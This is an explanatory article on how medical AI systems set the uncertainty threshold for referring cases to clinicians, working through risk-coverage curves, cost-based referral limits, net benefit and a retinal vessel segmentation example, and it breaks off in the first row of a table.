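# How to Set the Uncertainty Threshold at Which Medical AI Refers a Case to a Clinician

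## What is an uncertainty referral threshold, and what changes when it moves?

An uncertainty referral threshold is the uncertainty score above which a medical AI system passes a case to a clinician instead of acting on its own output. The system produces this score with each prediction to indicate how uncertain the prediction is. Researchers have built such systems to look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, cancer in mammograms and malignant nodules in thyroid ultrasound. Papers also use the terms "deferral", "rejection" or "abstention" for referral, and "selective prediction" for the whole arrangement.

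The threshold, written τ (tau), is the most uncertainty the system will tolerate, so raising it means fewer referrals and lowering it means more. Published values need care because papers define τ differently. In *MedBayes-Lite* (2025), a proposed uncertainty layer for medical decision support, τ is a minimum level of confidence, so a higher τ means more referrals. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, use τ for the share of images that go to an expert. Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, use it for the share that the AI keeps. With a τ of 0.8, 80% of cases therefore go to a clinician in the Band paper and 20% in the Konuk paper.

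### From image to referral

The model takes in an image and outputs a prediction, usually a probability that disease is present. The system then computes an uncertainty score for that prediction and compares the score with the threshold τ. If the score is above τ, the case goes to a clinician; otherwise the system's prediction stands. Nobody knows the right diagnosis at that moment, so the system uses the score as a stand-in for the chance of error.

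Coverage is the share of cases the system keeps, and the referral rate is one minus coverage. A case is usually a patient or an image, but it can be as small as a pixel. In segmentation, where a model outlines an organ or a tumour, every pixel can have its own uncertainty score. Researchers grade the outline with the Dice score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the predicted outline overlaps a reference outline.

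Uncertainty scores can be computed in several ways. Predictive entropy takes the least computation because it uses only the predicted probability p. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, it is −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p). With natural logarithms, its maximum is 0.69, at p = 0.5, and it falls to 0.33 at p = 0.9 and 0.06 at p = 0.99.

Another method uses dropout, which switches off a random subset of a network's units during training. If engineers leave dropout on when the trained network makes predictions, repeated passes over the same image give slightly different answers, and the spread of those answers is the uncertainty score. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) did this for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. They used the average of the passes as the prediction and the standard deviation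 as the uncertainty.

Test-time augmentation runs the same network on altered copies of an image and checks how well the predictions agree. The system flips or rotates the image, alters its contrast or adds noise, as the review *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (2022) describes. Konuk and colleagues used 128 altered copies per image. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018) applies the method to outlining structures in medical images.

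Some teams instead train several models separately and measure how much they disagree. Disagreement can be low even when entropy is high. If five models all return a probability of 0.5, their disagreement is zero, but the entropy of their average is at its maximum.

### Two thresholds that are easy to confuse

The decision threshold is the predicted probability above which the system calls a case positive. The referral threshold is the level of uncertainty above which the system refers the case to a clinician instead of classifying it.

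Two images from the retinopathy study show the difference between the decision threshold and the referral threshold, τ. The first had an average prediction of 0.36 with a spread of 0.14, and the second had an average of 0.68 with a spread of 0.27. At a decision threshold of 0.5, the network correctly labelled the first image healthy and wrongly labelled the second diseased. If τ is 0.2, the system keeps the first label and refers the second image to a clinician. Lowering the decision threshold to 0.3 changes the first label to diseased but doesn't change which image is referred. Raising τ to 0.3 instead changes neither label, but the system no longer refers the second image, so its wrong label stands without review.

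The decision threshold need not be near 0.5. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that it should follow from the medical consequences of each kind of error, not from a statistical optimum. Their example is a model for ovarian tumours, where experts often recommend advanced surgery once the probability of cancer reaches 10%. A system that refers the highest-entropy cases first will send a woman with a predicted probability of 0.50 (entropy 0.69) to a clinician before a woman at 0.10 (entropy 0.33), although the second woman is exactly at the 10% threshold and the choice between operations is much closer for her.

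Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, use separate thresholds for uncertainty and probability of malignancy. An image goes to a radiologist if their five models disagree too much. For the rest, the system suggests no biopsy when the probability is low, recommends biopsy when it is high, and refers the image to a radiologist when it is in between. They set the uncertainty threshold to let about 80% of images through, but 31% of the 5,000 images went to a radiologist because intermediate probabilities led to more referrals. Staff time budgeted from the uncertainty threshold alone would have been insufficient.

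Other systems use a single score for both jobs. The mammography system in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) classes exams below a lower cut-off as confidently normal and exams above an upper cut-off as confidently suspicious, and it refers everything in between to a radiologist. The width of the band between the cut-offs acts as τ.

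### One thousand patients

In an invented cohort of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease. Working alone, the model flags 85 of them (true positives) and misses 15 (false negatives). Among the 900 healthy patients, it raises 90 false alarms (false positives) and clears 810 (true negatives). A referral threshold τ then sends the 200 patients with the highest uncertainty scores to clinicians.

| Group | Patients | True positives | False negatives | False positives | True negatives | Recall | Precision | Specificity |
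|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, no referral | 1,000 | 85 | 15 | 90 | 810 | 85% | 49% | 90% |
| Referred | 200 | 18 | 12 | 60 | 110 | 60% | 23% | 65% |
| Retained | 800 | 67 | 3 | 30 | 700 | 96% | 69% | 96% |

Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of diseased patients whom the model calls positive. It is 85 of 100 before referral and 67 of 70 among retained patients. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive calls that are right, which is 85 of 175 before referral and 67 of 97 among retained patients. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the model calls negative, which goes from 810 of 900 to 700 of 730.

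The error rate falls entirely because referral removes a group in which the model does badly, not because the model has improved. It is wrong about 72 of the 200 referred patients, or 36%, and about 33 of the 800 retained, or 4%. Referring 200 patients at random would, on average, have removed about 21 errors and left the error rate unchanged at 10.5%.

The 96% recall applies only to the 70 diseased patients whose cases the system retained, not to all 100 people with the disease. The system found 67 of those 70 and missed 3, and the other 30 are waiting for a clinician. The miss rate is therefore 4.3% of retained diseased patients, or 3% of all diseased patients. Whole-system performance, meaning accuracy over all 1,000 patients including the clinicians' decisions, remains unknown until clinicians have read the 200 referred cases and it is known how often they were right.

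Real data show the same shift. In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) set a cut-off to keep at least 90% of a separate calibration group, then applied it to 811 patients. It kept 90.6% of them overall. However, it kept 94.1% of the benign cases and only 83.4% of the malignant ones. Cancers made up a third of the patients and 58% of the referral queue. That could be useful, since clinicians would spend a larger share of their time on cancers, but the overall coverage figure gives a poor idea of who is in the queue. The system also kept 46 cancers that it had labelled benign, which is 20.8% of the cancers it kept and 17.4% of all cancers.

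### The risk–coverage curve

Changing τ changes which cases are retained. The risk–coverage curve plots the error rate among retained cases (the risk) against the share of cases retained (the coverage). In the cohort, risk is 10.5% at full coverage and 4.1% at 80% coverage. Some authors instead plot generalised risk, which divides the number of errors among retained cases by the total number of patients. At 80% coverage, that is 33 in 1,000, or 3.3%.

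Lowering τ usually improves results on the retained cases because it removes the most uncertain cases from that group. If the model errs more often on those cases than on the retained group as a whole, its average error on the rest must fall. In the retinal study, Leibig and colleagues found that accuracy on the remaining images was at least 90% when they referred the most uncertain 20%, against about 87% when they referred 20% at random.

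Referring more cases takes more of clinicians' reading time, and each further batch tends to catch fewer errors. In the cohort, the 200 referrals catch about one model error for every three patients. The remaining 33 errors are spread among 800 people, so the next batch of referrals cannot catch errors at nearly the same rate. A weak model requires many referrals from the start. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) describes a model that was right on 35% of all encounters in a set of hospital records. Accuracy on the encounters the system kept reached 64% only when it kept 23% of them, and 86% when it kept 8%.

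How steeply the curve falls depends on how well the score ranks errors, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. In *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, Albzour and Lam (2026) compared a single network with an average of two networks on 917 images of cervical cells. Accuracy was 96.6% for the single network and 97.3% for the pair, a difference that could be chance. When they added predictions in order from most to least confident, the single network made its first error at 18.3% coverage and the pair at 72.8%. That gap overstates the difference, because one badly ranked image can determine where the first error occurs. The area under the curve is a more reliable measure, and the pair also did better on it, with about half the single network's area on average over five test splits.

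In the same comparison, the pair of networks ranked its errors better than the single network but was worse calibrated. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of disease, about 30 of them will have it. Only the ranking matters if a threshold refers a fixed share of patients, but calibration matters as well if the threshold relies on the probability itself, such as "refer if the chance of error exceeds 5%". The pair also missed 14 abnormal cells, while the single network missed 10. The curve doesn't show this difference because it counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as the same error.

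Referring more cases can also lower accuracy. Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, tested several uncertainty scores on about 101,000 retinal photographs, 3% of which showed glaucoma. With most of the scores, balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) rose as the system referred more images, but with repeated dropout passes it fell steadily. Their network applied dropout at a single point near its end, while the network in the retinopathy study applied it after every convolutional layer, which may partly explain the result. They also found that a small change in the threshold τ sometimes made the referral rate jump, in places to 100%, because the scores bunched together near zero. In such a system, τ gives only very coarse control over the referral rate.

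Another limit of using the curve to choose τ is that it leaves out the errors clinicians make on the cases they receive. As Konuk and colleagues point out, if a falling curve is the only guide, referring everybody seems best.

### Three places a threshold can come from

We therefore need a criterion from outside the curve to choose a point on it. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) stated the problem in three ways, by assigning a penalty to each referral, limiting the error rate among retained cases, or requiring a minimum coverage. They proved that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which ranks cases by the expected loss if the system decides and refers those above a cut-off. The proof assumes that this ranking is known. Given a good ranking, people who argue from costs, standards or staffing disagree only about where to put the cut-off.

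The most direct way to set the threshold is to refer a patient when the expected harm of letting the system decide is greater than the burden of the clinician's time and the patient's wait. Many teams avoid this method because it requires them to express a missed cancer and twenty minutes of a radiologist's day in the same unit.

Instead of weighing errors against referrals, a hospital can set a required level of performance on retained cases and pick the highest τ that meets it. In the cohort, referring 200 patients brings the error rate to 4.1%, so a 5% limit would require slightly fewer referrals. But the limit applies to the average error rate, which hundreds of easy patients pull down, so the few retained patients just below the threshold can each have a risk well above 5%.

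The threshold can also be set by how many cases clinicians have time to read. If they can read 200 of 1,000 cases, the system ranks the cases from least to most uncertain and places τ between the 800th and the 801st. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends a limit of this kind when the exact cost of a referral is unknown and the bottleneck is how fast people can work through the queue. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (2025) caps referrals at 25% by default and picks the thresholds that perform best under the cap. In breast screening, cut-offs mostly act on a cancer score and not on a separate measure of uncertainty. The review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, includes one study that chose its cut-off to spare radiologists about half of all exams. A threshold set by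 capacity guarantees at most the workload, and the error rate depends on where that coverage falls on the curve.

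## How do the costs of missed disease, false alarms and referral set the threshold?

A calibrated model gives a patient a probability p of disease. If the system calls the patient negative, it is wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. If it calls the patient positive, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, where F is the cost of a false alarm. If it refers the patient, the cost is r, which covers the clinician's time, the patient's wait and the expected harm from the clinician's mistakes.

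The system should take whichever option costs least. It should therefore refer when p × M and (1 − p) × F are both greater than r, which gives two limits on p:

- below r/M, the system calls the patient negative;
- above 1 − r/F, it calls the patient positive;
- between those limits, the patient goes to a clinician.

Only the ratios between the three costs matter, because doubling all three leaves both limits unchanged. A hospital therefore has to decide how many referrals it would accept to prevent one missed cancer (M/r) and how many to prevent one false alarm (F/r), but it doesn't have to put a monetary value on either.

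Referral is worth using only if r is less than M × F/(M + F), because otherwise the limits leave no gap between them. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) states this condition for two-class problems. If r is higher, the system should decide every case itself, with a decision threshold of F/(M + F), the probability at which a negative call and a positive call have the same expected cost. When a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, this threshold is 1/3, the value that *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives for detecting osteoarthritis. The usual default of 0.5 minimises cost only if the two errors cost the same.

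### The rule applied to bladder images

Prat, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal large language models for bladder tumor detection in cystoscopy*, tested four of OpenAI's general-purpose models on 1,754 images from 23 patients' cystoscopies, which are examinations of the bladder with a thin camera. They assigned a cost of 2 to a missed malignancy, 1 to a false alarm and 0.15 to each image the system referred. These costs give a lower limit of 0.15/2 = 0.075 and an upper limit of 1 − 0.15/1 = 0.85. The table shows these limits and how they move when one cost changes.

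| Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a referral | Negative below | Positive above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.0075 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.33 (no referrals) |

Raising the cost of a miss from 2 to 20 cuts the lower limit to a tenth but doesn't change the upper limit, because a positive call can't miss disease. One miss then counts as much as 133 referrals instead of 13.

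To set their limits, Prat and colleagues tried pairs in steps of one percentage point on 287 validation images and kept the pair with the lowest total cost. For GPT-5 with their most detailed prompt, the search gave 0.05 and 0.85. The upper limit matches the formula exactly, but the lower one is stricter than the formula's. If GPT-5's probabilities had been calibrated, 0.05 would have been the right limit for a miss that costs 3, not 2.

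The probabilities were not well calibrated, though. On average, GPT-5's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 9 percentage points. If more than 7.5% of the images it rated at 6% were malignant, the search would have pushed the lower limit below 6%. Chance may also have affected the limit, since few of the 287 images can have had probabilities between 5% and 7.5%.

With these limits, GPT-5 kept 62% of the white-light images and was right about 98.1% of them. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because they cover all 1,433 white-light images, including the 287 that the team used to choose the limits. Sending every image to a urologist would cost 0.15 per image. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply a cost of about 0.25 per image if GPT-5 decides every image alone, partly because it used a decision threshold of 0.5 although the costs imply 1/3. With referral,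 the cost falls to about 0.07. Under the team's costs, then, the model was worth using only with the option to refer.

For GPT-5-Nano, the smallest model, the lowest-cost policy in the search was to refer every case. Prat and colleagues treat this result as degenerate, but it follows from the rule. The system should refer every case if the model is wrong on more than 7.5% of even its most confident negative calls and more than 15% of its most confident positive ones.

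The team included 0.15 as a small penalty so that the search wouldn't refer every case. They didn't base the figure on a study of urologists' time, and both limits depend on it.

A very low limit is also hard to check. With a miss cost of 20, the system would have to distinguish a risk of 0.5% from a risk of 1%. Even if all 287 validation images had a true risk of 0.75%, only about two would be malignant, too few to tell whether the limit is in the right place. The search moved in one-point steps, so it would also have skipped this limit.

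Hu's general formulas allow the cost of referral to differ between sick and healthy patients. Suppose a referral still costs 0.15 for a healthy patient but costs 0.5 for a patient with cancer, because the wait delays treatment. If a miss costs 2 and a false alarm costs 1, the referral band becomes 0.09–0.63. The upper limit falls a long way because, for a patient who very probably has cancer, waiting for a second opinion is worse than starting treatment now.

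### Why an entropy threshold gives the wrong limits

Entropy, the uncertainty score computed from p alone, is the same for p and 1 − p, so an entropy threshold refers cases in a band symmetric around 0.5, such as 0.15–0.85 or 0.30–0.70. But the limits r/M and 1 − r/F are symmetric around 0.5 only if M and F are equal.

With the cystoscopy costs, no entropy threshold can produce the band 0.075–0.85. A threshold of 0.42 gives the correct upper limit but raises the lower limit to 0.15. A patient at 0.10 then gets an automatic negative with an expected cost of 0.20, compared with 0.15 for a referral. Lowering the threshold to 0.27 corrects the lower limit but moves the upper one to 0.925, so patients between 0.85 and 0.925 go to a clinician unnecessarily.

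These losses are small because a miss costs only twice as much as a false alarm. If a miss costs 20, a system with an entropy threshold of 0.42 clears a patient whose probability of disease is 0.14. The expected cost of clearing that patient is 2.8, nearly 19 times the cost of a referral. The system would need a threshold of 0.044 to refer everyone with a probability above 0.0075, and it would then also refer everyone up to 0.9925.

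An uncertainty score that works is the expected cost of the better automatic call, which is the smaller of p × M and (1 − p) × F. With this score, the referral threshold τ is r. In the ovarian tumour example from Van Calster and colleagues, the decision threshold of 10% implies that a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. With F = 1 and M = 9, the expected cost is 0.9 for the woman at 0.10 and 0.5 for the woman at 0.50, which reverses the order that entropy gives.

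Franc and colleagues define a "proper uncertainty score" as one that ranks cases in order of expected cost. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, entropy is proper only when both errors cost the same. Changing the threshold τ can't fix a wrong ranking, because it changes how many cases the AI refers but not their order.

Teams that prefer to work with the chance of error can set separate thresholds for negative and positive calls. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, do this outside medicine, for a model that predicts whether the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. They assign penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. The system refers a "safe" prediction if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a "too warm" prediction if that chance exceeds 33%.

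The experiment by Yu and colleagues also shows how much the results depend on accurate probabilities near the threshold. They trained a second model to estimate the chance of error from six signals, including entropy and disagreement between models. It ranked errors slightly better than the first model's plain confidence did, but its cost was higher (0.567 per day, compared with 0.416) and it sent more days to review (44%, compared with 31%). This was probably because it had to estimate risks close to 1% from only 1,195 examples. When they repeated the comparison with 12 different predictive models, the second model beat plain confidence on six.

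### Chow's rule, and Pauker and Kassirer's

C. K. Chow, who worked on machine recognition of printed characters, set out the cost rule for equal error costs, most fully in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If every error costs 1 and a rejection costs c, the machine should reject whenever p lies between c and 1 − c. With c = 0.15, the band is 0.15–0.85, the same band that an entropy threshold of 0.42 produces. For two classes, an entropy threshold is Chow's rule on a different scale, so using one means assuming, as Chow did, that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

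*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities only near its limits. With c = 0.2, for example, a system that knows p is above 0.8 can make a positive call without knowing whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. If the probabilities are inaccurate near the limits, the rule loses its guarantee of the best trade-off, as *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows. That paper proposes a separate threshold for each class, even when the errors cost the same.

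Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, sets the two limits without using probabilities. He reads them off the curve that plots a classifier's recall against its false-positive rate, so they apply to the classifier's raw output, whatever its scale. He tried seven sets of costs on a neural network that predicts diabetes, using records of 768 women. In four of the sets, rejection was never worthwhile. Across the other three, he doubled the cost of errors twice, and the limits widened from 0.20–0.25 to 0.10–0.70 and then to 0.10–0.90. With the widest limits, the system rejected 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of the others.

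Rejection failed in four cases partly because Tortorella gave rejected cases no credit for the correct diagnosis a second examiner might reach. A correct automatic decision earned between 25 and 400 points, while a rejected case lost 12.5. A hospital that counts benefits as well as harms should credit referred patients with the benefit they will probably receive from the clinician, or it will refer too few patients.

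*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, 1980) derives a similar rule for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test, or treat straight away. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a "testing" threshold, treat without further tests if it is above a "test-treatment" threshold, and order the test if it is in between.

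The link to referral is easiest to see with a perfect test. Suppose treatment gives a benefit B to a patient with the disease and does harm H to a patient without it, and the test has a cost or risk r.

- Withholding treatment gives 0.
- Testing gives p × B − r, because only patients with the disease receive treatment.
- Treating everyone gives p × B − (1 − p) × H.

Testing is better than withholding treatment when p is above r/B, and better than treating when p is below 1 − r/H. These are the same limits as before, with B, the lost benefit of treatment, as the cost of a miss and H, the harm of needless treatment, as the cost of a false alarm. Pauker and Kassirer also account for test errors, which narrow the range where testing is best from both ends, just as a clinician's errors would narrow the range for referral.

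Trials measure the benefits and harms of a treatment but not the cost of a "rejection", so the clinical version is more practical than Chow's. For a disease with an established treatment, a team building a referral system can often take M and F from the same evidence that doctors use to decide whom to treat.

### Fixing an error rate or a workload instead of a cost

A hospital that doesn't want to set a cost of referral can instead set a maximum error rate, perhaps from a clinical performance standard, or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues proved that the best policy still keeps every case below some cut-off in expected cost and refers every case above it. Otherwise, the system might keep a case with an expected cost of 0.3 and refer one with an expected cost of 0.1. Swapping the two would lower the total expected cost by 0.2 without changing the number of referrals. When cases fall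 exactly at the cut-off, Franc and colleagues' policy keeps some of them at random to meet the target precisely.

An example with ten invented patients shows how the three approaches are related. If the AI decides every case automatically, the patients' expected costs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.40 and 0.60.

- If a referral costs 0.20, the system keeps the first seven patients.
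- If the average cost among retained patients may not exceed 0.06, it also keeps seven, because their average is 0.057 and adding the eighth would raise it to 0.081.
- If the system must handle at least 70% of patients, it keeps the same seven.

A hospital that sets an error limit also sets an implied cost for referral, even if unintentionally. If the limit on the average cost in this example were 0.10, the system would keep eight patients and refer the ninth. That is the right choice only if a referral costs between 0.25 and 0.40. If staff calculated the implied cost before adopting a limit, they could see whether they agree with it.

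Fixing an error rate or a workload removes the need to state the referral cost r, but not the need to compare a miss with a false alarm. Both the ranking of cases and the average cost depend on that comparison. A limit on the plain error rate, for instance, gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight.

### Net benefit

Net benefit is the most common way to bring the relative cost of errors into the evaluation of a prediction model. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, gives the formula for a decision threshold t and n patients:

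net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the weight given to a false alarm relative to a miss. At t = 10% it is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset the benefit of finding one case. Analysts compare the resulting net benefit with that of treating everybody and with zero, the net benefit of treating nobody.

In the cohort of 1,000 patients, the model's 85 true positives and 90 false alarms give a net benefit of 0.085 − 0.090/9 = 0.075 at t = 10%, which is equivalent to finding 75 patients with the disease per 1,000 with no false alarms. At t = 50%, a false alarm is as bad as a miss and the net benefit is 0.085 − 0.090 = −0.005, so treating nobody would be slightly better. Hoessly shows that a model beats treating nobody exactly when its precision is above t, and this model's precision is 49%. It beats treating everybody when the rate of disease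 among the patients it classifies as negative is below t, and here that rate is 15 in 825, or 1.8%.

The formula has no term for referral, so it can make referral look harmful. After the system refers 200 patients, it has 67 true positives and 30 false positives left, and the net benefit at t = 10% falls from 0.075 to 0.064 because the 30 people with the disease in the referral queue are no longer counted. If clinicians diagnosed all 200 correctly, the net benefit would rise to 0.094 before subtracting the cost of their work. That would be a gain of about 19 cases found per 1,000 patients, or one for every 11 referrals. A hospital that thinks finding one more case is worth more than 11 referrals should accept the arrangement.

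We can use net benefit to compare systems at a given t, but not to choose t. Hoessly warns that the result is arbitrary if t doesn't reflect the real harms and benefits of the action in question.

### Thresholds chosen without stated costs

Many papers set the threshold τ using a rule that doesn't explicitly include costs. Each rule still implies a cost for errors and referrals, which we can often calculate.

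One common approach is to pick the threshold that best separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-inspired Open Set Learning for Retinal Anomaly Identification*, trained a model to sort retinal photographs into nine categories and give each an uncertainty score. They set the threshold, τ, at 0.1158, the value that maximised 2 × TPR − FPR on their validation images, where TPR is the share of wrong predictions that the system refers and FPR is the share of correct predictions that it refers.

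When a model is right on most images, the factor of 2 makes catching an error worth much more than twice as much as avoiding an unnecessary referral. This is because TPR is a share of the model's few wrong predictions, while FPR is a share of its many right ones. If the model is wrong on 3% of images, the system at the best threshold refers any image whose chance of error is above roughly 1.5%, about half the model's average. This implies that one error is worth about 66 referrals. For a model that is wrong on 20% of images, the same formula makes an error worth only 9 referrals. The weight given to an error therefore depends on the model's accuracy, which has nothing to do with what an error does to a patient.

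On the internal test set, the threshold sent 9.75% of images to an ophthalmologist, and the model had classified about five in six of those correctly. On an outside set of images with ambiguous features, it sent 47.55%, and the model had classified nearly two thirds of those correctly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the extra labour, but whether it is excessive depends on how much harm an error does, which they don't state. Their formula also weights all errors equally, so calling a detached retina normal counts the same as confusing two mild conditions.

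Other teams look for the elbow of a curve, the point after which further referrals bring little improvement. *ConfTriage* (Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose language model to judge from written descriptions whether lung nodules are malignant. The team plotted the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, against the share of cases that the language model decided, and chose the threshold at the elbow, 0.28. The system refers a nodule if its calibrated probability of malignancy is within 0.28 of 0.5 (between 0.22 and 0.78), so a higher threshold means more referrals. These referrals go to a specialist neural network, not to a clinician.

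By the cost rule, limits of 0.22 and 0.78 are right if a miss and a false alarm are each about 4.5 times as bad as a referral. Few chest physicians would call a missed lung cancer and a false alarm equally bad, but the method weights them equally because it centres the band on 0.5 and uses the F1 score, which gives both errors the same weight. The elbow also depends on what counts as "little improvement", and Islam and colleagues give no clinical reason for their choice. They later advise developers to choose the threshold so that sensitivity stays at or above 95%, which is a different judgement that a clinician could dispute directly.

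Wei, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores*, also count a missed cancer and a needless biopsy as equal errors in a method they apply to prostate cancer. In their theory, the best referral interval for minimising the number of errors is centred on the risk score at which the probability of cancer is 0.5. They suggest setting its width by looking for kinks in the risk–coverage curve.

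A third approach combines several goals in a weighted sum. Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, in *DEGRE*, a paper from the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2026, choose the τ that minimises a sum of three terms:

- the amount by which accuracy on retained cases falls short of a target;
- the distance between the referral rate and a target rate;
- the calibration error.

Their targets were 99% accuracy and 5% referral. They present the weight on each term as a way for clinicians or administrators to express their priorities, but they don't report which weights they used.

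The weights matter a great deal when a system can't meet both targets. Suppose accuracy and the referral rate have equal weights, accuracy is below its 99% target and referral is already at its 5% target. Referring one more patient in every 100 is then worthwhile only if it raises accuracy by at least one percentage point, which means practically every extra referral would have to catch an error. Equal weights therefore penalize a referral about as much as a wrong diagnosis.

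In the published results, systems stayed near the referral target but missed the accuracy target. When detecting bleeding on head CT scans, the version with five models referred 6.7% of cases and was right on 92.9% of the rest. These percentages fit a test set of 30 scans, with two errors among the 28 that the system kept. On a second set of scans for bleeding in the skull, it referred 7.4% and was right on 95.4% of the rest. Another method in the same comparison reached 97.6% on that set but referred 61% of the scans. A hospital should decide whether catching more bleeds justifies that many referrals, but here the unreported weights determined the trade-off.

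The referral-rate term also penalises any deviation from 5%, even below it, so a system that reaches 99% accuracy while referring 2% of cases scores worse than one that reaches it while referring 5%. The accuracy term counts a missed bleed and a false alarm equally.

A team can state costs openly without agreeing on them. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which studies whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence, reports results for seven cost ratios. As the cost of a false negative rises from a tenth of the cost of a false positive to nine times that cost, the decision threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.10. A medical team could do the same with a referral band. With the cystoscopy costs for false alarms and referrals, raising the cost of a miss from 1 to 20 moves the lower limit from 0.15 to 0.0075 and leaves the upper limit at 0.85. Colleagues who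 disagree about the cost of a miss within that range would therefore disagree only about patients whose probability of cancer is between 0.75% and 15%, and they can count how many such patients the clinic sees.

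## When can a segmentation task accept lower precision for higher recall?

The cost rules so far apply to decisions about patients. A segmentation model classifies individual pixels, often hundreds of thousands per image, and misclassifying one pixel rarely has any consequence by itself. Seedat (2020) relied on this difference in *MCU-Net* when choosing a referral threshold for a system that outlines blood vessels in retinal photographs. Doctors use such outlines to help diagnose and treat diabetes, hypertension and hardening of the arteries.

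Seedat used 40 photographs with the vessels already marked, 20 for training and 20 for testing. He trained a U-Net, a standard network for outlining structures in medical images, on 1,000 random patches from the training photographs and tested it on 100 random patches from the test photographs. Dropout stayed on during prediction, and Seedat used 20 passes because the uncertainty estimates settled after about that many.

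Most of the uncertainty scores that Seedat compared, including entropy, were high across most of the area the network had outlined. Seedat chose the variance between passes because it was high mainly on the narrow branches, where the network had the most difficulty.

The referral threshold τ was a proportion of the highest uncertainty in each case. Seedat moved it from 0.1 to 0.9, removed the cases above it, and measured accuracy, precision, recall and AUROC on the rest. (AUROC is the probability that the network scores a random vessel pixel above a random background pixel.) Accuracy, AUROC and recall held steady up to 0.6 and then fell, so Seedat proposed 0.6. Seedat did not list precision among the measures that held steady, explaining that the measures count pixels, so there is "tolerance of marginally lower precision in favor of higher recall".

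In this experiment, recall stayed flat as τ rose to 0.6, so raising τ reduced referrals without improving recall, and probably lowered precision somewhat. The usual way to trade precision for recall is to lower the decision threshold, so the system marks more doubtful pixels as vessel. Seedat's claim about pixels is relevant to both thresholds, because anyone who measures precision and recall at different values of τ has to know how much a drop in either measure matters.

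### Why a false pixel can cost little

The paper does not justify accepting lower precision, but there is a reasonable argument for it. When a system classifies patients, each false positive may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. In vessel segmentation, a false positive is a pixel that makes a vessel look slightly wider, which does harm only if enough such pixels lie together to change something a doctor measures or acts on.

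Missed pixels are more likely than false positives to lie together. A wide vessel that loses a row of pixels along its edge still appears on the map, but a branch two pixels wide can vanish completely or break into fragments. The map then gives the wrong number of branches and the wrong total length. The network is also less accurate on narrow branches, so many of its missed pixels probably belong to them.

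A clinician checking the outline can also see and delete a false branch, but may overlook a missed one because nothing on the screen marks it. Uncertainty scores may have the same weakness. *Improving PET/CT-Based Whole-Body Lesion Segmentation Using Prediction Uncertainty-Augmented Models* (Biswas, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that uncertainty identified false positives better than missed cancer lesions in whole-body scans. If that holds generally, favouring recall shifts a system's errors towards the kind that referral is more likely to catch.

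The test was easier than the real task because it compared wrongly classified pixels only with correctly outlined lesion pixels, leaving out the correctly classified background. In practice, a clinician has to find a missed lesion somewhere in that background, so the test doesn't show how well uncertainty would help them find it.

### The arithmetic for one image

Vessels fill about 10–15% of the pixels in a retinal photograph. Suppose an image has 100,000 pixels, 12,000 of which are vessel, and a network can run at three settings, each marking more pixels as vessel than the one before.

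| Setting | Vessel pixels found | Vessel pixels missed | False pixels | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Dice | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 75% | 83% | 95.2% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
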